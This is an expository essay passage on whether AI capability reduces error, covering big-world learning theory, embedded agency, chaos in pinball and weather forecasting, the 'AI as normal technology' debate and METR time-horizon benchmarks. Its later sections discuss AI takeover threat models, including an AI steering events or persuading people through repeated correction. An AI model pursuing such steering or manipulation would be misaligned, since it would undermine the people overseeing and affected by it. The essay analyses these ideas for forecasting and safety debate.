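The argument from the size of the world comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to achieve goals. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call their version the big world hypothesis. As Jeen quotes it, the hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can neither perceive the environment's full state nor represent the best action for every state, so it must learn to make sound decisions with a limited understanding.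 A summary of a talk by Javed in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, adds that this would remain true even with infinite data, so the agent's model is misspecified.

Javed and Sutton think the problem will persist as computers become more powerful, because the same computing power makes the world more complex for the agent. According to Jeen, they give two reasons. The first is that more computing power lets agents sense the world in more detail, and finer data is harder to simulate. Jeen's example is that smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The second is that the world will contain more complex agents. An agent can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves as nearly random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, it would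 have to model AlphaZero's whole way of playing.

Better sensing supports this view less than it appears to. A sharper camera gives an agent more to describe, which makes a complete model less attainable, but it does not make the cars in a street harder to count, because the agent can discard the detail it does not need. The presence of other agents is a stronger reason. When they improve, even predicting what they will do next can become harder. This applies only where the outcome depends on them, so it matters more in markets and games than in predicting how a bridge will bear a load.

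Jeen does not claim to know who is right. He expects the world to remain big in the short run and thinks it will probably get smaller in the long run, but he does not say by how much. If it stays big, he expects agents to keep using approximate models to plan a short way ahead, because anything more ambitious would be futile. Javed similarly concluded in his talk that the promising methods for a big world are those that use little computation and never stop learning.

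### When complexity outgrows ability

Javed and Sutton's argument depends on whether an agent's resources can keep up with the complexity of what it has to learn. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, analyzes a simple version of this problem. One of N possible states of the world is true. In each period, an agent guesses which state is true, then receives a signal that gives some information about it. The agent's memory can take only M different values, so it cannot store everything it has seen. Leung calls the world small if N is small relative to M, and big otherwise.

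An agent with limited memory will keep making some errors however much data it receives. For example, suppose there are two possibilities, and each signal points to the true one two times in three. The agent keeps a counter with four positions, which it moves up when a signal points to the first possibility and down when it points to the second. It guesses the first possibility whenever the counter is in the upper half. Even after millions of signals, it is right only 80% of the time, because a short run of misleading signals can move the counter to the wrong half. With ten positions, it is right 97% of the time. An agent that could remember every signal would become practically certain of the truth.

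When there are many possibilities, they have to share the memory. Leung proved that if M grows fast enough for N divided by M to fall towards zero, the lowest achievable share of wrong guesses also falls to zero. If M grows only in proportion to N, or more slowly, and no small group of possibilities holds much of the initial probability, that share rises towards 100%. An agent could therefore have a vastly larger memory and still do worse, because the number of possibilities had grown just as fast. If one possibility starts with a probability of one half and the others share the rest equally, the agent can do no better in the limit than being wrong half the time.

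In a big world, it can even be optimal for an agent to ignore some possibilities entirely, especially those that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. Leung gives the example of a person trying to work out why their team performs badly. If the person has limited memory and is fairly confident of their own ability, it may be best for them never to consider that they are the problem, and to use all the evidence to learn about their teammate. Two agents that start with the same beliefs and see the same signals forever can end up disagreeing because one has more memory than the other.

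The theorem can support either of the first two views. If ability grows faster than complexity, errors disappear, and if it does not, they persist or get worse. The theorem cannot be used to predict which will happen, because the growth of complexity is one of its assumptions. The result for big worlds also assumes harsher conditions than most real situations. First, it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, whether the agent names a neighbouring possibility or one at the other end of the range. Second, it assumes a fixed limit on how informative any single signal can be, which a capable agent may be able to exceed by building better instruments or designing sharper experiments.

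### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The size of the world also causes trouble for the standard theory of ideal reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store an accurate model of it in every detail.

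Alexei can use Bayesian reasoning. He gives each hypothesis on a list an initial probability, then shifts probability away from those that fit his observations badly. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer could run it, and its success depends on being able to compute things that the world it reasons about cannot.

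What Alexei has and Emmy lacks is realizability, the condition that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers. One can see its value by scoring predictions. Suppose an agent loses log₂(1/p) points when something happens to which it gave probability p, so that calling a certainty a coin toss costs one point. If a Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis an initial probability of w, then its total loss, however long it goes on predicting, exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most

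log₂(1/w)

If w is one in a million, the limit is about 20 points, which is the loss from giving 50% probability to each of 20 events that were certain to happen. There is no limit if the truth is not on the list, because w is then zero.

An agent that cannot model its domain accurately can become practically certain of something false. Suppose it observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by around 100, which makes the odds around 2¹⁰⁰ to one in favour of one of the hypotheses. If the tosses continue long enough, the agent will eventually become just as certain of the other hypothesis, and then change back. More data does not help, even though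 the agent follows the rules of probability perfectly throughout.

Adding a fair coin to the list would fix this error, and a more capable agent can be expected to avoid many errors of this kind because it can hold more hypotheses. But Demski and Garrabrant are discussing hypotheses about the whole universe, and no embedded agent can store even one that is exactly right. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, adds that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. That model would be as big as the agent itself, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

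A reader pointed out that this is not strictly true, because some fractals contain exact copies of themselves. But the copies must keep getting smaller forever, and a computer with finite memory has no room for that. A better reply is that a large world may have a short description. An agent could perhaps store the laws of physics on a page, but it would still have to work out what they imply, which can take far more computing power than storing them. Emmy will often be uncertain about the consequences of rules she already knows, which Alexei never is. MIRI lists this "logical uncertainty" as a separate problem for agents that are part of their world.

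None of this proves that an embedded agent will make serious errors. Demski and Garrabrant say that losing realizability ruins theoretical guarantees, but an agent can do well without a guarantee. Humans are embedded agents too, and we predict eclipses accurately without a hypothesis that is correct down to the last atom. How serious an agent's errors are depends on how far the best hypothesis it can hold differs from the truth about the things that affect its plans, and the size of the universe alone doesn't determine that difference.

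### A formal model of an agent inside its world

Researchers have often studied big worlds by artificially limiting an agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wanted the limit to follow from the agent being part of the world. They define a kind of environment that can run any computer program and in which every part follows the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, but suitable arrangements of cells can carry out any computation.

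An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells. Some hold its internal state, some receive input from the rest of the grid and some produce output. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent that interacts with its surroundings only through these inputs and outputs is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment. They also proved that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. The second result is not very informative, because it would also hold for an agent that never made a mistake that mattered to anyone.

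Their main results concern a measure they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the sequences are the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that only repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple to describe. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future. To score highly, an agent has to behave in ways that are complex but predictable from its past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity sets both upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity it can reach. Every finite agent therefore has a limit, though a larger agent can reach higher interactivity.

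Nobody can compute K in general, so they also developed a practical version. Its score is the difference between the prediction errors of a learner that has stopped updating and those of one that continues. They proved that an agent seeking to maximise this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it scores lower than it could have. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a learner that has stopped scores zero. The proof describes what this goal rewards, and does not show that the real world forces every agent to keep learning.

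Their experiment had no external environment. The agent saw only its own actions and tried to choose ones that were hard for its current predictor to predict but easy for one that kept learning. The researchers compared two kinds of network for choosing the actions. A deep network with only linear layers learned to produce actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves, and it sustained its score. Making it deeper raised the score substantially, while making it wider helped only slightly. A deep network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, came to produce actions with no predictable structure, and its score collapsed.

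This result is surprising if the main constraint is how much a network can represent, because a stack of linear layers can express only linear functions and the network that failed could express many more. The failed network lacked a way to keep learning stably as its own behaviour changed. At least in this experiment, the errors came from the learning method rather than from a world too big for the agent. A better method might remove such errors.

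### Models that are accurate enough

The strongest reply to the big world hypothesis is that capable agents will find useful abstractions and lose little by ignoring everything else. People seldom need a complete model of anything. A map that shows only roads, for example, may be perfectly accurate for driving. Leung's agents similarly ignore possibilities that make little difference to their payoffs.

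Jeen's heating and cooling experiments offer a practical example. He compared the learning controller described earlier with an ordinary rule-based controller, the kind most heating equipment uses, which has no learned model. In two of the three simulated buildings, the rule-based controller's emissions were about 8% and 1% lower than the learning controller's, with similar temperature control. In the third, where a controller could also adjust airflow, the learning controller's emissions were 31% lower. Jeen infers that learned control is worth having only when there are enough things to adjust. He also warns that a few hours of data will not be enough to learn a usable model of a more complicated system.

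In the Game of Life, an abstraction can save a lot of calculation, but it can also fail. Calculating the colour of a single cell 100 steps ahead may require the present colour of all 40,401 cells in a square 201 cells wide. But the game contains gliders, patterns of five black cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 25 cells further along the diagonal after 100 steps, without calculating anything else.

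The prediction is exact as long as nothing gets in the way. If another pattern is approaching from outside the area the observer has checked, the two may collide, and the rule about gliders doesn't predict what happens next. The observer would then have to notice the problem and go back to calculating individual cells. MIRI lists using models at several levels of detail among its problems for embedded agents, and Demski and Garrabrant describe moving smoothly between such models as an open problem. A more capable agent would presumably have better abstractions and check a larger area. Whether it would make fewer errors depends on whether it also starts relying on predictions further ahead, since the area it would have to check grows with the square of the number of steps.

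## The view that some error cannot be removed by any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that there is a low ceiling on how well any mind can do some tasks, because nobody can measure the physical world exactly and small measurement errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast. This problem doesn't arise in the Game of Life, where an observer can read every cell exactly and make a prediction certain by checking a large enough area. Heninger and Johnson accept that an AI could far surpass people at many other tasks.

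This view concerns chaotic systems, in which the gap between two almost identical starting states grows by a roughly constant factor in each step, leading to very different outcomes. The rules may be simple and fully known, so the agent's model can be correct. The agent will still predict wrongly because it doesn't know precisely where the system started.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat pinball table. The ball moves without friction and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

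Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance e apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least e/R (in radians). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the two paths spread apart at an angle of at least 2e/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

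(2L/R) × e = 5e

Each bounce thus multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have struck the centre of a disk could miss the disk.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
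|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Ten times better measurement adds only about 1.4 bounces (log 10 / log 5), whether the player starts with a ruler or a microscope. A millionfold gain in precision, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

Heninger thinks that nobody could place the ball more precisely than this, even in principle, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. That seems too strong, because the uncertainty principle would allow much finer placement of something as heavy as a pinball. The exact limit hardly matters, though, because precision ten million times finer would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, and the motion of the atoms in the disks would probably spoil the prediction before then.

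Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict better than humans can after eight bounces. Heninger and Johnson add that, in fairly simple chaotic systems, one can still predict statistics, such as how often something happens in the long run, but in more complicated systems the statistics themselves may change unpredictably.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

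Pinball is an idealised case, but weather forecasters have measured their errors for decades. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts for the next few days have improved at what looks like a linear rate. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially, while forecasting becomes exponentially harder with each extra day. They say that beyond about ten days, a simulation of the atmosphere predicts the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place.

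The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are somewhat longer. One study found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds gave 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 in the tropics, and averaging many forecasts gave about 23.

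The weather may in one respect be harder to predict than pinball. Every tenfold improvement in precision lets a pinball player predict 1.4 more bounces, so there is no fixed limit to how far ahead the player can predict, though each extra bounce takes greater precision. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. If so, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and each later one half as much as the one before. The total gain would never reach eight days. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

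AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, but they do not show the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, started pairs of forecasts from almost identical states. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, while in the AI models small differences grew no faster than large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models that give probabilities also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors, although they do spread errors from small scales to large ones.

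Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The AI learns how those processes affect large weather patterns on average without having to track them, and so avoids the errors they would add to the forecast. The team compared four published versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, each with a different time step. The version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a one-hour step behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

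In a simplified artificial atmosphere, models trained on complete data also forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse than models trained on coarse data. Extra information cannot make the best possible predictor worse, so the models with complete data must have been far from the best possible. Their small mistakes about the fast variables grew. The error was therefore reducible in principle, and the simpler models avoided much of it by not forecasting the fast variables.

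None of this shows that the two-week limit is wrong. With real starting conditions, the best of these models still gave useful forecasts for only about nine days. Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit more directly by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had actually happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, forecasts stayed useful by the conventional standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

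The adjustments used knowledge of the future, which no forecaster has. The starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce, so the adjustments were not simply a way of memorising the answers. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, after four days. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults. And if GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, as other models of its kind do, it may forecast further ahead partly because its simulated atmosphere is easier to predict than the real one. Vonich and Hakim say only that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

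Still, AI weather models give reason to be wary of confident claims of impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day resembling today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns from the records, and 40 years of data was enough for them to make forecasts.

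### Whether people are already near the limit

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will seldom outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They argue that in many other areas, chance makes irreducible error high and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

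Narayanan and Kapoor name two such areas. One is forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, where they expect no meaningful AI advantage over trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter because they think control of AI is much more tractable if it cannot greatly outperform people who use AI themselves. They admit they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration, so a narrow AI lead might not settle whether the predictions are right.

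Their argument has two premises: irreducible error is high, and people are already close to it. Either can be true without the other, so there are four kinds of task. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates three of them with tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball, and the history of weather forecasting illustrates the fourth.

| | People close to the best possible | People far from it |
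|---|---|---|
| Little irreducible error | Tic-tac-toe | Chess |
| Much irreducible error | Pinball between the disks | Weather ten days ahead, in the 1960s |

Meteorologists in the 1960s had good reason to believe in a limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts, and they were right that they could not forecast a month ahead. But forecasts kept improving for decades, so anyone who had inferred from the limit that forecasters were already close to it would have been badly wrong.

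High irreducible error can also make people look closer to the limit than they are. Suppose the best possible forecaster would give an event a probability of p, and somebody else says f. The expected squared gap between f and the outcome, which forecasters call the Brier score, is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If p is 30%, the best possible expected score is 0.21. A person who says 40% can expect 0.22, which is within 5% of the best. But their estimate is ten percentage points too high, and someone who knew the right figure could make good money betting against them.

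*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view to measuring the fastest human runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The best known forecasters were professional pundits in 1980, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) by 2010, and teams of superforecasters by 2020. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the leaders' accuracy for the limit. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

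This history is a good reason to doubt that today's best people are at the limit. It is weaker evidence that much room for improvement remains, because a series of ever smaller gains would also produce a new champion every few years. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the remaining room from the size of past advances, such as the lead that chess programs now have over human champions. If a prediction market stands at 50% on an event that will happen, the best possible AI's forecast would average 54%, 56% or 62% on his three estimates. He gives 70-30 odds that AI will go well beyond the best people instead of levelling off near them.

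Those analogies are loose, as he admits, and forecasting may not resemble chess. But the range is useful because even its upper end is far from omniscience. Both sides could be roughly right, since one stresses how little anyone can know about next year's wars and the other stresses how valuable an improvement of a few percentage points would be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the dispute as a test case that should be decided by about 2028. AI systems have already matched the best human forecasters, but only a clear and lasting lead would refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

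### Whether intelligence helps less over longer horizons

Barak and Edelman make a related argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that a sophisticated forecaster can beat a rule of thumb by a wide margin at short range, but its error rises with the horizon until it matches the rule of thumb's, after which extra ability doesn't help. They expect AI to be a far better engineer than any unaided person, because others can evaluate a bridge or a program on its own merits. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

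Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored only 0.85 above average, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

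The same figures also support the opposite conclusion. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees had scored 0.4 standard deviations above the average, those of firms with 25 to 249 employees 0.6, and those of the largest firms 0.85. If running a larger company involves planning further ahead and managing more people, intelligence seems to matter more there, or at least boards select for it more. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the gap between doctors and executives. If companies also want charisma, and few people have both charisma and exceptional intelligence, companies will hire less intelligent leaders even if intelligence helps a great deal, but an AI need not face the same trade-off.

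AI Impacts accepts that the benefit of extra intelligence falls as a system becomes harder to predict, but points out that it does not fall to zero, because finding the best rules of thumb is itself difficult. One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that people cannot match, so the argument would have to rule out all such plans. Another denied that engineers and scientists work on short horizons, citing the Poincaré conjecture. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone could tell whether the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

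Even a small advantage can decide a long contest. Suppose two companies face a series of equally important, independent choices, and one of them does better 52% of the time. That company has about a 62% chance of being ahead after 100 choices, and about an 89% chance after 1,000. Real decisions vary in importance and affect one another, and one disaster can outweigh many small gains. But Barak and Edelman's conclusion requires the advantage to be close to zero, and diminishing returns alone do not show that it is.

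### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger concludes from his calculation that someone who cannot predict a system cannot plan to do consistently well in it. But his own description of professional pinball suggests that players can do consistently well by mostly keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Critics replied that the limit on predicting the ball therefore does not imply a similar limit on the score.

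Besides avoiding chaos, one can manage without prediction by choosing a plan that works in most circumstances. The drive described earlier takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A driver who cannot predict the traffic can allow 40 minutes and, if the delays follow a bell curve, arrive on time about 98% of the time. The irreducible error is unchanged, but it seldom makes the driver late. The driver wastes an average of ten minutes per trip, which a better forecast would reduce.

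An agent may also be able to steer events as they unfold, without foreseeing all of them. AI Impacts ridicules stories in which an AI says something that alters its listener's tone of voice, and so starts a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No mind could plan such a chain in advance, because chaos would disrupt it somewhere, but an agent might be able to observe each step and intervene again.

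On the pinball table, this can take very little force. Suppose a player can measure the ball's distance from its planned path to within 0.01 millimetres after every bounce, and then nudge it. After a nudge, the ball is at most 0.01 millimetres off. If each bounce multiplies that error by five, the ball will be at most 0.05 millimetres off when the player next measures it. Nudges of up to 0.06 millimetres (the deviation plus the measurement error) are enough to keep it on course indefinitely. Without nudges, a ball that starts 0.01 millimetres off is lost within five bounces.

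Steering replaces long-range prediction with many short-range predictions, so it depends on frequent measurement. If the player can act only every fourth bounce, the error can grow 625-fold between actions, and the nudges must be about a hundred times larger, a little over 6 millimetres. If the player can act only every fifth bounce, the error can reach 3 centimetres, and the ball may already have missed a disk.

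A player with weak control also cannot recover once the ball strays too far. Let u be the player's strongest nudge and x the ball's distance from its path. After a nudge and a bounce, the distance is 5(x − u), which is larger than x whenever x is more than 1.25u. If the strongest nudge is 0.06 millimetres, the player can correct any deviation of less than 0.075 millimetres. If a bump to the table knocks the ball 0.1 millimetres off its path, it will be 0.2 millimetres off after the next bounce, then 0.7, then 3.2, then nearly 16, even though the player pushes as hard as possible every time. An agent with weak control can therefore look completely reliable until it meets a shock slightly larger than usual.

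The weather shows how demanding this is outside a game. AI Impacts mentions that people can influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust their interventions every day as new uncertainties grew. They would also need to measure and act over a large part of the atmosphere. At present, it is much easier to limit hurricane damage by evacuating the coast or not building there.

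People may be easier to steer than storms. According to AI Impacts, chaos in nerve cells means that even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original after about a second, so an AI could not find the most persuasive words by testing them on a simulation. But it could listen to each answer and adjust its next sentence, making hundreds of corrections in an hour. Being able to adjust does not mean that an AI could persuade people to act against their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fail at that.

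Some actions cannot be corrected once taken. Someone who releases a self-spreading organism into the wild cannot adjust it after each generation, so they have to rely on what they predicted beforehand. They can test it first in a sealed greenhouse or on a remote island, but only the release will show how it behaves among species that were absent from the test.

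## AI benchmarks: error rates at fixed and at rising difficulty

More capable AI systems fail far less often when difficulty stays the same. Benchmarks can test this directly because every system attempts the same tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026), Lexin Zhou and colleagues gave 15 language models the same 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 existing benchmarks. Here are the results for five OpenAI models, from least to most capable.

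| Model | Share of questions failed |
|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 90% |
| Davinci-002 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 29% |
| o1 | 16% |

Part of this improvement could come from memorisation, because newer models' training data may have included some of the questions. The ARC-AGI tests guard against this by keeping some of their puzzles private. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

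ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and o3 solved fewer than 5% of its puzzles. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85% of them. A month later the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and the leading models scored below 1% at its launch.

### Why harder tests follow every success

Such a series of benchmarks would look much the same whether capability removes errors in daily use or errors return as systems take on harder problems. Systems eventually do well on every test, which seems to favour the first view, but there is always another test that they fail, which seems to favour the second.

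Suppose designers release each test when its difficulty is three units above the best system's ability, on the simple scale used earlier, and replace it when its difficulty is three units below. The failure rate on each test will fall from 95% to 5%, and the next test will start at 95% again. The designers' choices alone produce this pattern. Errors in daily use depend instead on how quickly users' tasks become harder, which benchmark scores don't measure.

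Counting failures on real work doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss a proposal to track what share of open issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, AI solves instead of people. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, points out that once AI can solve one type of issue, people will use it for all issues of that type. The issues still open will be the ones AI cannot solve, so anyone who tested it only on those would always find it failing.

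### Success plotted against demand

The demand ratings mentioned earlier avoid this dependence on the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated the questions, and on a sample its ratings correlated strongly (0.86 on average) with the levels five people had agreed on.

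To draw a model's curve for one ability, the researchers group questions by how much of that ability they demand, leaving out any that demand more of another ability. They plot the share the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. They define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If the test repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would not have changed.

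Every model succeeds less often as tasks become more demanding, but the most capable models' success rates generally start to fall at higher levels of demand. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Studies that conclude language models can reason and studies that conclude they cannot may therefore both be based on sound experiments.

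Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed the clearest gains at high demand. On questions that involved modelling other minds or picking out the relevant information, they still had some success at the highest levels, while the other models generally levelled off around level 4. The result for other minds rests on only about 300 questions. But knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, so a small reasoning model could beat a large older one at logic and still fail easier questions about chemistry.

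The curves are less informative about the hardest tasks than they look. Few questions were hard enough to defeat the best models, which still had a fair chance of success at level 5. The researchers also added an artificial point to every fit, with no successes at level 20, and gave it half of the total weight. The fitted decline therefore comes mostly from data up to level 5 but is partly assumed beyond it. Cambridge Judge Business School summarises the conclusion as AI being able to reason "only to a point", but the results are better evidence of where each model's limit lies than of whether every future model must have one. A later plot of 21 models' abilities against their release dates showed nearly all of the abilities rising in roughly straight lines, with no sign of levelling off.

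Demand ratings also help to predict which questions a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make these predictions and measured how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on benchmarks like those in its training data and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. Most of the drop came from the reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible. If better data does not fix the problem, the newest models fail in ways that ordinary ideas of difficulty do not capture well, and users will find it harder to tell which tasks are safe to give them.

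### Tasks measured in hours of human work

A task can be difficult just because it is long. If passing a test requires getting ten simple sums right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rate length separately, by how much time a competent person would need.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty solely by how long it takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which an AI succeeds in half its attempts. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times their successful attempts at each task, using estimates where it lacks reliable timings. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, then attempts each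 task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also compares the human completion times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor, because someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

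The following figures cover models from November 2025 to April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
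| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The two horizons are enough to recover the whole curve. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task, the odds of failure are

(t / h)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. It is about 0.8 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. On one-hour tasks, the estimated failure rate fell from 23% for Opus 4.5 to 9% for Mythos Preview, which came out about five months later. On eight-hour tasks it fell from 59% to 35%. But a user who gave Opus 4.5 one-hour tasks and then trusted Mythos Preview with eight-hour tasks would have seen failures rise from 23% to 35%. The fixed-task error rate fell, and the attempted-task error rate rose.

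By spring 2026 the best models were almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is faster than well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of it exceeding about 40 hours.

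### How far to trust the horizons

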